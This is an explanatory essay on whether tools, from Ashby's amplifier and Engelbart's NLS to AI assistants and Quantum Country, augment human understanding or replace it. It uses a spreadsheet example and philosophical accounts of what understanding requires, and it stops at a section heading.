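# Augmenting human understanding versus replacing it with AI

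## Two ways to use a machine for thinking

People have long used tools such as tally marks and slide rules to do part of their thinking. Since the 1950s, when electronic computers became available for research, engineers and psychologists have proposed machines that would increase the power of human thought, under names such as intelligence amplification, man-computer symbiosis and intelligence augmentation. These names cover two outcomes. A machine can help a person understand a problem that was too hard before, or it can provide an answer without improving the person's understanding. Anyone who designs or judges such a machine needs to know which outcome to expect, and often can't tell by examining the machine alone.

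Many current proposals involve a large language model, a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. What it has learned is stored in billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. This makes it an opaque system, meaning that people cannot follow its steps from input to output, even when its outputs are reliable. An AI agent is usually a language model that other software runs in a loop with tools. Given a goal, it searches, runs code or edits files, reads the output and picks its next step, perhaps hundreds of times before a person looks at the result.

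A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. It can connect the brain to a cursor, a robot arm or a language model. A coupling is any lasting link through which a person and a machine do mental work together, whether by keyboard or implant.

### One fault, found twice

Suppose a manager keeps a spreadsheet that forecasts staff costs. Costs are £40,000 a month until June, and a 6 per cent pay rise takes effect in July, so the forecast should be £42,400 a month from July. Instead, it shows costs rising every month, to about £56,700 in December. The manager asks an AI assistant what is wrong.

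In one version of the story, the assistant returns a corrected file with a short note saying it repaired one formula. The December figure is now £42,400, and the manager sends the forecast to the bank.

In the other version the assistant changes nothing. It highlights the cells that the December figure depends on, which are the November figure and the 6 per cent. Then it highlights the cells that November depends on, which are the October figure and, again, the 6 per cent. A step or two later the manager sees that each month's formula multiplies the month before by 1.06, so the sheet applies the same rise six times. The manager rewrites the formula.

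Both files end up correct, but the manager who received the finished file has to ask again when something changes. If the company puts the rise off until October, the manager who traced the cells can work out what the old formula would have done (three rises, and about £47,600 in December), and will know where to look if pension costs start to climb in the same way.

Tracing the cells was augmentation: the use of a tool that leaves the person better able to understand and solve problems. Receiving the file was substitution: the use of a tool that delivers the result without the person coming to understand it. Understanding here means grasping why something is so, and a person shows it by explaining the thing, applying it and saying what would change if the facts were different. (Philosophers have argued over whether it takes more than that.)

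Augmenting and replacing understanding are two ways to use an assistant, and the same assistant can be used for both. Its design makes one use more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A curious manager could learn just as much by comparing the repaired formula with the old one, and a bored one could click through the highlighted cells until the assistant supplied the answer.

Substitution isn't a fault in itself, either. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013), a blog essay, gives a harmless example: the average photographer would rather buy an easy camera than learn to use a professional one, and loses nothing he wanted. The essay contrasts him with the professional barista, who has good reason to master a difficult machine, and with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who cared more about whether a system rewarded learning than whether it was easy on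 the first day. By that standard, the corrected spreadsheet was the better service if the manager will never open it again, but the worse one if the bank calls next week with questions.

### Understanding a result and contributing to it

Whether a person understands a result and whether they did some of the thinking that determined it are separate questions. Saying that one manager was "in the loop" and the other wasn't treats them as one.

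Questioning a person without the machine tests whether they understand. To test whether they contribute, an evaluator can replace them with someone who agrees to everything and see whether the results change. A person can pass either test and fail the other.

| | Contributes to the result | Does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands it** | The manager who traces the cells, finds the repeated pay rise and rewrites the formula | An actuary who reads an assistant's calculation after it has gone out to the client, and could explain and redo every line |
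| **Does not understand it** | A patient at an eye test, who says which of two lenses is clearer and knows no optics | A clerk who approves every change that an AI agent proposes and has no means of judging any of them |

In an eye test, the prescription depends on the patient's answers, and someone who said "about the same" every time would go home with the wrong glasses. But the patient couldn't explain the prescription, and the optician doesn't need him to.

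A person in a joint system is vestigial when they are still present but no longer do any of the system's thinking. The clerk is entirely vestigial, because clicking to approve takes no thought, even though the law or the company's rules may require it. The manager is not vestigial, and neither is the patient, however little he understands, because his judgements guide what happens.

The actuary is harder to classify. She thinks about the calculation and may learn a good deal, but the client would have received the same calculation if she had been on holiday. She contributes nothing to the system's output, though she has done well if her aim was to understand it. Which of these matters more depends on the purpose of pairing her with the machine. A small change would make her a contributor. If she read the calculation before it went out and had the power to stop it, she would contribute even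 in months when she found nothing wrong, because a colleague who approved everything would eventually let an error through.

When a device reads the body, the person's contribution to the thinking has to be a judgement or an idea. If a camera watches a driver's eyelids for signs of sleep, the driver supplies data to the car but does none of its thinking. The same would be true of someone with a brain implant that only measured tiredness.

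### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

One of the earliest proposals puts its user in roughly the position of the eye-test patient. It came from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) began with the complaint that people had built a civilisation too complicated for them to understand. He argued that no genius would rescue them, because intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. Muscles had once set a similar limit, but a modern workman commanded a thousand horsepower, ten thousand times the roughly one-tenth of a horsepower his own body produced. An amplifier with the same ratio for intelligence would give its user an IQ of a million.

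Ashby set aside the question of what intelligence really is and wrote that we have problems and want answers. Any random process will produce answers if it runs for long enough. He took as an example an equation of 13 symbols, each of which could be any of 50 letters and signs. There are 50<sup>13</sup> such strings, or roughly 2<sup>73</sup>, so about 73 binary digits can encode the equation. Reading the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits, he calculated that a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But it also produces every false equation of the same length. A mathematician, unlike the air, can pick out the true equation, so Ashby treated intelligence as the power of appropriate selection.

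Ashby argued that a machine can select better than its designer. He answered the objection that it can select only what it was built to select by pointing out that medieval engineers could have "proved" in the same way that no machine would ever multiply a man's strength. A stoker multiplies his strength in two stages. He uses a little energy to shovel coal, and the coal releases a lot. Selection can also work in two stages, as when a gardener picks a sieve and the sieve picks out the stones. In Ashby's example, he hesitates between two plumbers and settles on Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

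The machine consists of two coupled systems. One is the thing to put right, say an economy. The other is the solver, which is built to rest only when it receives a signal that the desired condition holds. Until then it keeps disturbing the economy with changes drawn from a random source. The pair can settle only in a state where both parts can rest, so if it settles, the condition holds. Ashby had a small working example, the homeostat, in which four boxes of components acted on one another until four needles stayed at the centre. He had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers and left the device to find one that worked. He describes the solver as rejecting state after state "without further reference to the designer".

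Ashby spent half the paper on whether this could ever be fast enough. With a thousand quantities to set and a hundred possible values for each, there are 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, too many to ever search through. If each quantity can be settled separately, the search takes only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial a second. He thought that social and economic systems often divide into such nearly independent parts. But he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately, so the figure of about a day is an illustration rather than an estimate.

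The person's part is to name the condition. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine then looks for an organisation that is stable at those values. Nothing in the design requires the user to understand the organisation it finds, though Ashby never says outright that the user will fail to. *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff's dictionary entry on the idea, similarly says that the designer need not know the full range of alternatives among which the amplifier chooses. Ashby's textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, goes further with the example of a radio containing three circuits. Its owner may know only what the switch does to the sound and nothing about what is inside, but Ashby still counts it as an act of design when the owner sets the switch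 and gets what he wants.

Here the machine contributes a solution that people need not understand, and the weak point is the criterion for judging it. A government could meet all three of Ashby's figures with a curfew and forced labour. Someone who understood why the proposed organisation was stable would notice the coercion, but someone who saw only the figures would not.

*because i say so thats why*, a Back of Mind blog post that applies Ashby's principle to present-day AI, argues that there is always a human in the loop. It leaves open where the human sits and how many times the system calls on him in each round of feedback. Both are good questions for a designer, but the number of calls alone is a poor measure of how much the human contributes. A clerk who approves everything may be called on fifty times an hour and add little, while someone who chooses the criterion well contributes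 a great deal by deciding once.

IEEE's topic page *Intelligence Amplification* traces the concept both to Ashby and to the computer system that Engelbart built for knowledge workers in the following decade. Using one label for both is unfortunate, because Ashby's device would amplify selection, wherever it took place, whereas Engelbart wanted to make people themselves more capable.

### Licklider's symbiosis

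The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the person much more to do. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its title from biology, where symbiosis means that two unlike organisms live in close union. His model was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it and is that insect's only source of food.

Licklider distinguished this from what J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", in which the human operator supplies the initiative, direction, integration and criterion, and the machine is only equipment that extends an arm or an eye. He also distinguished it from the reverse, which he saw in some of the large computer-centred control systems of his day. Automation had taken over most of the work in these systems, and people did what had proved infeasible to automate. They were there "more to help than to be helped", and Licklider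 suggested that North might call such systems "humanly extended machines". Their operators fill real gaps, but their share of the work shrinks each time engineers close a gap, and nobody chose the leftover tasks so that the operators would understand the whole system.

In a symbiosis, the person would set the goals, form the hypotheses, set the criteria, judge the results and handle the very unlikely situations that no program covered. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. Licklider most wanted help before a problem has a clear form. He wrote that people who can think a problem through in advance don't need symbiosis. It is needed when people work by trial and error, and a computer could reveal a flaw in the reasoning or an unexpected turn in the solution as they go. The manager who traced the cells was working in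 roughly this way.

His evidence that such a partner would help came from the spring and summer of 1957, when he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting, or telling an assistant how to plot. Once, he had to compare six experimental measurements of how speech intelligibility depends on background noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. Making the data comparable took several hours of calculation. He could then see what he needed to know within a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to attempt largely by how much clerical labour it would take.

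The log covered only Licklider himself, who called the sampling inadequate and hoped that his pattern wasn't typical. It also recorded how he spent his time but not what he learned from the work, a gap he didn't mention. Perhaps anyone given the finished comparison would have seen the answer in seconds, in which case a machine can take over the 85 per cent and leave understanding as it was. Or perhaps Licklider saw it in seconds because he had just spent hours finding out how six definitions differed. In that case, some of the clerical work was part of the thinking, and a machine that takes it over removes some of the understanding too.

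He did not expect the partnership to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered unique to it, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines by themselves would not be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He thought those years should be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

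Licklider argues for pairing people with computers because each does some things better than the other. This argument fails once the machine does every part better, because the person then adds nothing to the result. Even then, an actuary who reads a finished calculation can come to understand it. But the reason to build machines that help her understand it would have to be something other than better output, and Licklider's paper doesn't give one.

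## How Engelbart and his successors built tools that change thinking

Licklider's case for symbiosis rested on what a person and a computer could produce together. Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, made the person's comprehension part of the goal. His report to the US Air Force's research office, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it as far as he needs to, and solve it. The gains he listed include better comprehension, and some comprehension of situations that used to be too complex. But a machine that only gave answers would satisfy half of the list, which also includes "speedier solutions", and Engelbart would accept any mixture of the gains.

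The report differs from Ashby's amplifier in its assumption about where solutions come from. Engelbart supposed that the decisive step on a hard problem comes from a person's "mental structure", whatever organisation of images and concepts in the mind gives them understanding and judgement. Everything the person and their equipment did before that step served to build up this structure. Engelbart didn't claim to know how it forms. It might grow like a garden, or come together through practice like a basketball team. He thought designers could learn what helps by trial, without waiting for a theory of the mind.

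Engelbart opens with an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect places walls and windows, looks at the result from the road, and moves things. When he asks about glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and he decides what to do about it. In 1962 it was safe to assume that the person would take the decisive step, because no machine could. That is no longer a safe assumption, since the assistant that repaired the manager's spreadsheet took that step itself, and the manager's mental structure didn't change.

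### The trained person as the thing to design

Engelbart wanted to improve a system he called H-LAM/T, short for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. Methodology is the person's procedures and strategies for organising work, and training gives the person the skill to use the other three. A better screen therefore changes one part of the system, and its value depends on what the person does with the other parts.

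Engelbart saw a hierarchy of processes inside the system. To write a memo, someone plans it, develops the material, composes the text, produces a copy and distributes it. Each of these contains smaller processes, down to the pencil stroke, and writing the memo is a small part of a larger process, such as settling a budget. Deciding what to do next is also a process, and it draws on the same limited talent as the work it directs. Engelbart compared this to a chain of contractors, each of whom plans, writes specifications and supervises the contractor below, except that one person has to do every job in the chain. If keeping track of the plan takes less effort, the person has more left for the problem.

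A change near the bottom of the hierarchy can make new processes possible further up. Engelbart's example was an imaginary writing machine, a fast electric typewriter that hides a code in the ink and shape of each character. When the writer runs a pencil-like stylus over a printed line, the machine simply types that line again. Writers usually leave a paragraph where it is if moving it means retyping ten pages. This machine lets them write a first draft in any order and assemble the second from pieces of the first. Because a disorganized draft is now easy to rearrange, they can follow a more complicated line of thought. They can also keep special files to use in several pieces of work at once, which would have been too much trouble before. Changes higher up also affect the lower levels, because the new way of working creates a use for small skills and features that had none.

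Engelbart expected better ways of handling symbols to help people form better concepts, which they could then use to devise still more powerful ways of handling symbols. He wrote that most people who thought about computers as aids to the intellect saw only the first pass through this loop.

Engelbart wanted evidence that the tools people use to handle symbols affect how they think. Making a tool worse was easier than making it better, so he tied a pencil to a brick. A seven-word sentence took 7 seconds on a typewriter and 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting. Writing with the brick was slower than either, and less precise. Anyone who tried to hurry had to write larger, and writing the passage twice tired the arm. Engelbart then asked how commerce, government and mathematics would have developed if every pencil had been as heavy as a brick. He supposed that people would have calculated less,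 argued less carefully on paper and experimented less with new concepts.

The experiment measured only handwriting. The idea that slow writing leads to different thoughts is an inference, and Engelbart claimed only that the brick gave his hypothesis "a little intuitive substantiation".

### Bootstrapping and NLS

No existing theory could predict which redesign would help, so Engelbart called for experiments. He proposed starting with computer programmers. If a prototype made them more effective, they could use it to build a better one, and so on. He planned to seek the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He later called this bootstrapping.

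Engelbart's group built NLS, short for "oN-Line System", during the 1960s and demonstrated it in San Francisco in December 1968. People edited text on a screen, using a keyboard, a five-key handset and a new pointing device, the mouse. NLS kept each document as a hierarchy of numbered statements. Readers could view only the top two levels, or only the first line of every statement, and then open the branch they wanted. Links led from a statement in one file to a statement in another. Two people in different places could work on the same text while talking over an audio and video connection. The group wrote its own programs, plans and documentation in NLS, so the people bothered by a clumsy command could fix it themselves.

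These changing views of a document put a principle from the 1962 report into practice. Engelbart had written that a computer could store a person's argument in a form that hardly anyone could read and still display whatever view of it he needed, such as every statement that bears on one consideration. The user could tell whether a view was right because the argument was his own and people had written the rules that produced the view, so the computer wasn't opaque in the way a language model is.

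### Kay and Papert

Alan Kay, at the Xerox PARC laboratory in the 1970s, and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, made the computer a medium for learning, above all for children. Matuschak and Nielsen (2019), in *How Can We Develop Transformative Tools for Thought?*, credit Kay with arguing that a medium is a more powerful goal than a tool. A medium in this sense is an environment with its own objects and actions, in which people can have thoughts they couldn't have outside it.

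Papert's medium was Logo, a programming language in which a child steers a "turtle" that draws a line as it moves. To draw a circle, the child tells the turtle to go forward a little and turn a little, over and over. This introduces the child to differential geometry, the mathematics of curves and surfaces. Papert hoped children would learn mathematics by spending time in "Mathland", much as they learn French by living in France.

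In his talk *What Everyone Gets Wrong About AI and Learning*, the science presenter Derek Muller says that children became proficient at programming the turtle, but that the skill did not transfer to other kinds of reasoning. He covers this briefly, among many other classroom technologies, and he doesn't address whether the children understood circles any better. Matuschak and Nielsen have a different doubt. As far as they know, no professional geometer uses Logo for serious work, so they wonder whether it leaves out the most important ideas in geometry.

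### Carter and Nielsen's font tool

By the 2010s, programs could learn patterns from examples without a designer having to write those patterns down. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) asked whether such a program could give people new operations to think with. Their main example is a tool for designing fonts.

A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. The tool uses a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce new things of the same kind. The model was trained on more than 50,000 fonts and can draw a letter from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. These numbers work like coordinates on a map. Each point is a font, nearby points are similar fonts, and many points are fonts that nobody has designed.

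To make an operation called "bolder", the user picks some bold fonts and some that aren't bold. The tool averages the coordinates of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

*b* = (average of the bold fonts) − (average of the non-bold fonts)

Suppose there were two coordinates instead of 40, and the averages were (5, 2) for the bold fonts and (3, 1) for the others. Then *b*, the "bolding vector", is (2, 1). To embolden a font at (1, 4) by half that amount, the tool moves it to (2, 4.5) and draws the font at that point. The user sees only a control that makes letters bolder. The same procedure can produce a control for italics, or for any other quality the user can collect examples of.

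When the font tool makes a capital A bolder, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the enclosed triangle at the top open, whereas simply adding pixels around the edges would soon fill it in. Professional designers make the same adjustments to keep the letter legible, but nobody wrote this rule into the model.

Carter and Nielsen use the tool to distinguish two conceptions of what computers are for. In cognitive outsourcing, a person asks the machine a question and gets an answer, as from an oracle. In cognitive transformation, the machine provides new objects and operations that the person absorbs and then thinks with, as people do with words, maps and algebra. They consider outsourcing important but find transformation a much more profound idea.

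The distinction resembles the one between substitution and augmentation, but the font tool shows that they are not the same. A novice who learns to think "a bit bolder, with less serif" has a new way of exploring designs. She may still have no idea why the crossbar drops in a bold A, and be unable to draw a good one on paper. Her thinking has changed, but the reason for the rule remains in the model. Carter and Nielsen recognise this gap and would prefer a model that identified such principles and displayed them, but they say that this is a long way off.

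A person can also absorb an operation that is wrong. In some models of faces, the direction for "more smiling" also makes the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. The font tool has milder faults. Very bold letters get rough edges and lose their serifs, and many capital Qs are missing their tails. Carter and Nielsen also doubt that one fixed direction can be right for every font, since designers use different rules to embolden serif and sans-serif fonts.

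Their essay reports no trial with users. They propose judging such tools in the long run by whether artists develop remarkable new styles with them and scientists reach an understanding they couldn't have reached otherwise. A quicker check would be to have one group of novices use the tool for a week while another studies printed examples of good bold letters. Both groups could then draw bold letters by hand and explain their choices.

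### The mnemonic medium

Andy Matuschak, a software designer who had led research at the online school Khan Academy, worked with Nielsen to build a website, Quantum Country, that did produce measurements. It looks like an ordinary introduction to quantum computing, but its first essay has 112 short questions embedded in the text. Readers think of each answer, check it, and mark whether they remembered. Some days later, an email invites them to answer again. In the 2019 version, each success lengthened the wait from five days to two weeks, then a month, and up to four months after five successes, while each failure moved the question back a step. Matuschak and Nielsen call this a mnemonic medium, meant to let readers choose to remember what they read.

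After six rounds of review, readers had gone an average of about 54 days between reviews of a question and still remembered the answer. The reviews took about 95 minutes in total, on top of roughly four hours of reading. These figures make the medium look slightly more effective than it is, because the schedule limited how fast the gap could grow, and some readers might have remembered for two months with no reviews at all. In his working notes, *Quantum Country readers reliably develop detailed retention for embedded questions*, Matuschak wonders whether the readers who kept going would have remembered anyway or already knew the material.

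A comparison between readers is more informative. For eight of the questions, Matuschak and Nielsen held back some readers' reviews for two weeks and let the others carry on as usual. This is the percentage of answers that readers marked as correct, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| | On first reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews as usual (16 readers)** | 89 ± 5 | 96 ± 3 |
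| **Reviews held back (25 readers)** | 91 ± 4 | 87 ± 5 |

The groups were small, and both kept reviewing the other questions. Some of those overlapped with these eight, which probably helped the second group and narrowed the difference.

*How Might We Learn?* (Matuschak, 2024) describes a later, stricter test, which removed nine questions from the essay for some readers and slipped them into their review sessions a month later. Most of these readers missed the three hardest questions, and about 15 per cent missed even the three easiest. In another group, which had practised the questions while reading and again a week later, at least 90 per cent answered each question correctly after a month. The extra round took them less than a minute. It also worked for the quarter of readers who had struggled most on first reading. Without any practice, most of that quarter forgot two thirds of the nine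 answers.

So the medium improves memory with very little effort, at least among people who keep returning to a website about quantum computing. It is much less clear whether it improves understanding, because the tests repeated the questions that readers had practised. When Matuschak uses such systems himself, he finds that after a few rounds he recognises the wording and parrots the answer. He suspects that he will remember it only when cued in exactly that way. He also doesn't always see which piece of knowledge applies to a real problem, and being able to apply knowledge is part of understanding it.

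Matuschak and Nielsen make a serious argument that memory comes first. Nielsen had often helped students who thought they were struggling with the deep ideas of quantum mechanics, when in fact they were unsure of every third word or symbol. He compares them to someone trying to write a sonnet in French with a vocabulary of 200 words. Herbert Simon and his colleagues found something similar in chess, where masters recognise somewhere between 25,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces and reason with them. One reader of Quantum Country reported that he followed a technical seminar for 40 or 45 minutes, when he had expected to be lost after ten.

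This makes a good case that people need to remember the basics to understand the subject, but not that remembering them is enough. One way to test that would be to show readers a quantum circuit that isn't in the essay and ask what would change if two of its parts swapped places. In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, Matuschak judges that he has strong evidence that readers who finish the reviews remember the text, but none yet that the effect carries over to many other subjects. In another note, *What’s the big-picture impact of the mnemonic medium on readers?*, he asks what the better memory is for, given that most of the readers came out of curiosity and had no serious use for the material.

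### Why the industry took the devices and left the method

The best evidence that a tool can change thinking is historical. Matuschak and Nielsen give the example of Hindu-Arabic numerals, which replaced Roman numerals in Europe. Someone adding 72 and 83 uses the fact that 2 + 3 = 5, and someone adding 27 and 38 uses the same fact to add the tens. The notation has a deep fact about numbers built into it, and it put calculations within reach of ordinary people. But plenty of schoolchildren carry the one without knowing why it works, so people can get answers even with this tool without understanding them. The success of numerals also isn't evidence that any particular piece of software will change thinking.

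The computer industry adopted the mouse, windows, links and word processing but largely ignored Engelbart's idea of redesigning methods, concepts and training along with the machine. In 2006 someone asked him how much of his vision had come about, and he replied, facetiously, "about 2.8 percent".

Engelbart predicted in 1962 that new equipment would normally enter the market slowly, differ little from what buyers expected and change their habits a little at a time. It is much harder for a company to sell new concepts and several months of practice than to sell a device, and many customers, like the photographer who wants an easy camera, would rather avoid the extra learning.

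Matuschak and Nielsen add an economic explanation. A new way of working on a screen is expensive to invent and cheap to copy. Adobe spent heavily on its drawing program Illustrator, and the makers of Sketch and Figma took some of its market without comparable research. Video game companies also face copying, but most games earn their money in the first few months, before copies do much harm. A tool that people need years to master can't rely on early sales in the same way. In *Tech industry culture rarely produces transformative tools for thought*, Matuschak also blames the way companies work. Toolmakers usually have no serious work of their own in which to use their tools, and deep research is slower than the industry likes. Programming tools, where Engelbart proposed to begin, are an exception because the people who build them also depend on them.

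All of this could explain why a good method was neglected, but it is equally consistent with a method that doesn't work very well, since the industry has had plenty of money and talent to find large gains if they existed. Matuschak and Nielsen reply that humanity hasn't tried very hard, and that the few small laboratories that did try made rapid progress. The field is small. Matuschak has funded his research through public donations and, according to his home page, *Tools for thought*, has been on leave from it since late 2025.

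Another defence is that a new way of thinking looks bad at first. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of particle interactions at a workshop in 1948, he baffled his audience, while Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra won immediate acclaim. Physicists later found the diagrams more powerful, although the two methods are mathematically equivalent. Carter and Nielsen conclude that designers should not insist on tools that a novice can use at once. They're probably right, since Feynman's diagrams would have failed a one-afternoon trial. But physicists came to accept the diagrams by calculating with them, so the story supports running longer trials of new tools rather than skipping trials altogether.

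Matuschak and Nielsen may also set too high a standard when they express disappointment that computers haven't been as transformative as language and writing. In a blog post on their essay, Mark Bernstein objects that this is the wrong comparison, and one that even Engelbart never claimed. A lower standard is easier to check, such as whether someone can explain and do more after a month with the tool than a similar person who went without it.

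Engelbart's framework suggests an objection to taking the tool away for that test. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole H-LAM/T system and said he was not trying to raise a person's native intelligence. On that view, testing an architect without his screen is like testing an accountant without paper. But Engelbart also assumed that the decisive step comes from the person's own mental structure. If a month of using the tool has developed that structure, the architect should still show some benefit when the screen is off.

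## What a person must be able to do to count as understanding

Turning off the architect's screen is useful only if the evaluator knows what to ask him next. He might remember many facts about his building without understanding why any of them are true, and a quiz on those facts wouldn't reveal this.

Suppose a reliable hospital pharmacist correctly tells two doctors, Reid and Shah, that codeine will harm one of their patients because his CYP2D6, a liver enzyme, is abnormal. Both doctors now know that the drug will harm him and can name the cause, but Shah also understands why. The enzyme turns some codeine into morphine, which relieves pain much more than codeine itself does. This patient's enzyme works so fast that an ordinary dose could give him enough morphine to slow his breathing dangerously.

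In a variation of this case, the patient's enzyme is still abnormal, but now it hardly works, and he has already swallowed a codeine tablet. Reid has learned only that codeine is dangerous for people with an abnormal enzyme, so he monitors the patient's breathing all night. Shah works out that the tablet will produce very little morphine. She expects the patient to be in pain rather than in danger, so she prescribes a different painkiller.

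Both doctors would have correctly said no to prescribing codeine for either version of the patient. Their answers differ only when someone asks what the drug would do, so an evaluator who asked only whether to prescribe it would have missed the difference.

Knowledge can be easy to get, and a person can know one fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who looks outside and knows that it is raining, without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more effort and involves seeing how things are connected.

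Understanding also differs from the feeling of understanding. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel was wary of the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can leave people satisfied, as conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt later replied that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. So a designer can't find out whether users understand by asking them.

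### What the person has to grasp

Jonathan Kvanvig, who helped revive philosophers' interest in understanding, holds that a person who understands a subject grasps the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. Shah would meet this standard because she can connect the enzyme, the morphine and the slow breathing, whereas Reid knows a cause and an effect but not what connects them.

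Kvanvig requires a person's grasp of a subject to be accurate, but allows it to be accurate by luck. He imagines a reader whose history book about the Comanche is full of errors, and whose dyslexia happens to make him misread every error as the truth. By Kvanvig's standard, this reader can come to understand the history. Others, including Duncan Pritchard, find that implausible, though Pritchard allows for a milder kind of luck. If a homeowner is surrounded by false but plausible stories about why her house burned down, and happens to ask the one person who knows about the faulty wiring, Pritchard accepts that she understands why it burned down. Testing the reader can't settle this dispute, because he would do as well as someone with an accurate book, so an evaluator who agrees with Pritchard has to check the book too.

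Catherine Elgin puts more weight on what people can do with the connections they grasp, such as apply them to new cases and draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

Alison Hills calls this kind of ability "cognitive control". Her example is someone who accepts, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. He may have only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. To understand, he must be able to work with the relationship between them. Hills lists six things that a person who understands why something is so can do in the right circumstances:

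- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- draw the conclusion when given the reason
- draw a similar conclusion when given a similar reason
- supply the reason when given the conclusion
- supply the right reason for a similar conclusion

Reid could do some of the things on this list by repeating what the pharmacist told him, but he would fail on the similar cases, such as the patient whose enzyme hardly works.

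de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, are concerned with how scientists use theories. They count a theory as intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the sides harder and more often. A student might get the right pressure by putting numbers into a formula, yet be unable to say beforehand whether it would go up or down. That student doesn't meet the standard. An easy way to test for it is to ask which way a quantity will change before letting anyone calculate.

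Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* describes understanding as grasping a model of what depends on what. A person understands a phenomenon if their model of the dependencies around it is accurate and comprehensive enough. Wrong dependencies make the model less accurate, and missing ones make it less comprehensive. Most of the familiar dependencies are causal, but some are not, such as a theorem's dependence on an axiom.

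On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and the context determines how much is enough. Dellsén notes that understanding human mating means something different to a physician, a psychologist and an ecologist. Before writing a test, a designer therefore has to decide which links the user needs. The model should also include what does *not* depend on what. Galileo improved our understanding of gravity by showing that a falling object's mass does not affect its acceleration. To test for this, a designer can add an irrelevant detail, such as the codeine patient's blood group, and see whether the doctor changes her answer.

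Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that someone could know all the dependencies and still miss a great deal. They use the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of a predator and its prey:

*dx/dt* = *αx* − *βxy*

*dy/dt* = *δxy* − *γy*

Here *x* is the number of hares, *y* is the number of lynx, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change. Hares multiply at a rate *α*, and *β* measures how quickly lynx eat them. The amount each eaten hare adds to the lynx population depends on *δ*, and lynx die at a rate *γ*. A person could know that all these factors matter without knowing that the two populations go through cycles, with a rise in hares leading to a rise in lynx.

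The same person might also get a changed case wrong. Suppose better grass makes the hares breed faster, so that *α* goes up. The point of balance moves to more lynx and the same number of hares, although the obvious guess is more hares. The number of lynx holds steady only when *δx* = *γ*, so *x* = *γ/δ*, which doesn't depend on *α*. The number of hares holds steady when *y* = *α/β*, which rises with *α*.

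Linnemann and Michels also expect a scientist to know where a model stops working. Someone who studies the fish in a lake by catching them in a net has to remember that the smallest fish can swim through the mesh. This is a fact about the method, not the fish, so it doesn't belong in a model of what the fish depend on. But anyone who didn't know it would draw false conclusions from the catch.

### Does understanding have to be true?

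Kvanvig thinks understanding requires truth. Elgin disagrees, because scientists learn a lot from models they know are false. The ideal gas law assumes that distant molecules exert no force on one another, which isn't true, but it helps people understand gases. Elgin compares such models to a paint sample in a hardware shop, which can show a customer what jonquil yellow looks like even if its color is slightly off. De Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, also observes that scientists often gain understanding from models that seem highly unrealistic or even fictional. His later definition requires an explanation to fit the evidence and be internally consistent, but not to be true.

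Michael Strevens has a good defence of the view that understanding requires truth. When the gas law sets the long-range forces to zero, it correctly indicates that those forces make no difference to the behaviour it explains. Dellsén allows for simplification in another way, because a model can gain more by covering more of the dependencies than it loses by getting some of them slightly wrong. But he also sets a limit, pointing out that someone could understand the abandoned phlogiston theory perfectly and still understand heat poorly, because the theory is radically false.

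A designer doesn't have to settle this argument to use a simplified explanation. Shah's account of codeine, for example, leaves out the kidneys, which clear the active by-products of morphine. It will work for most of her patients, but she could make a dangerous mistake with someone whose kidneys are failing. An explanation is good enough if it gives the right answers in the cases its user will meet and the user knows which cases it doesn't cover.

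### Is it more than knowing the cause?

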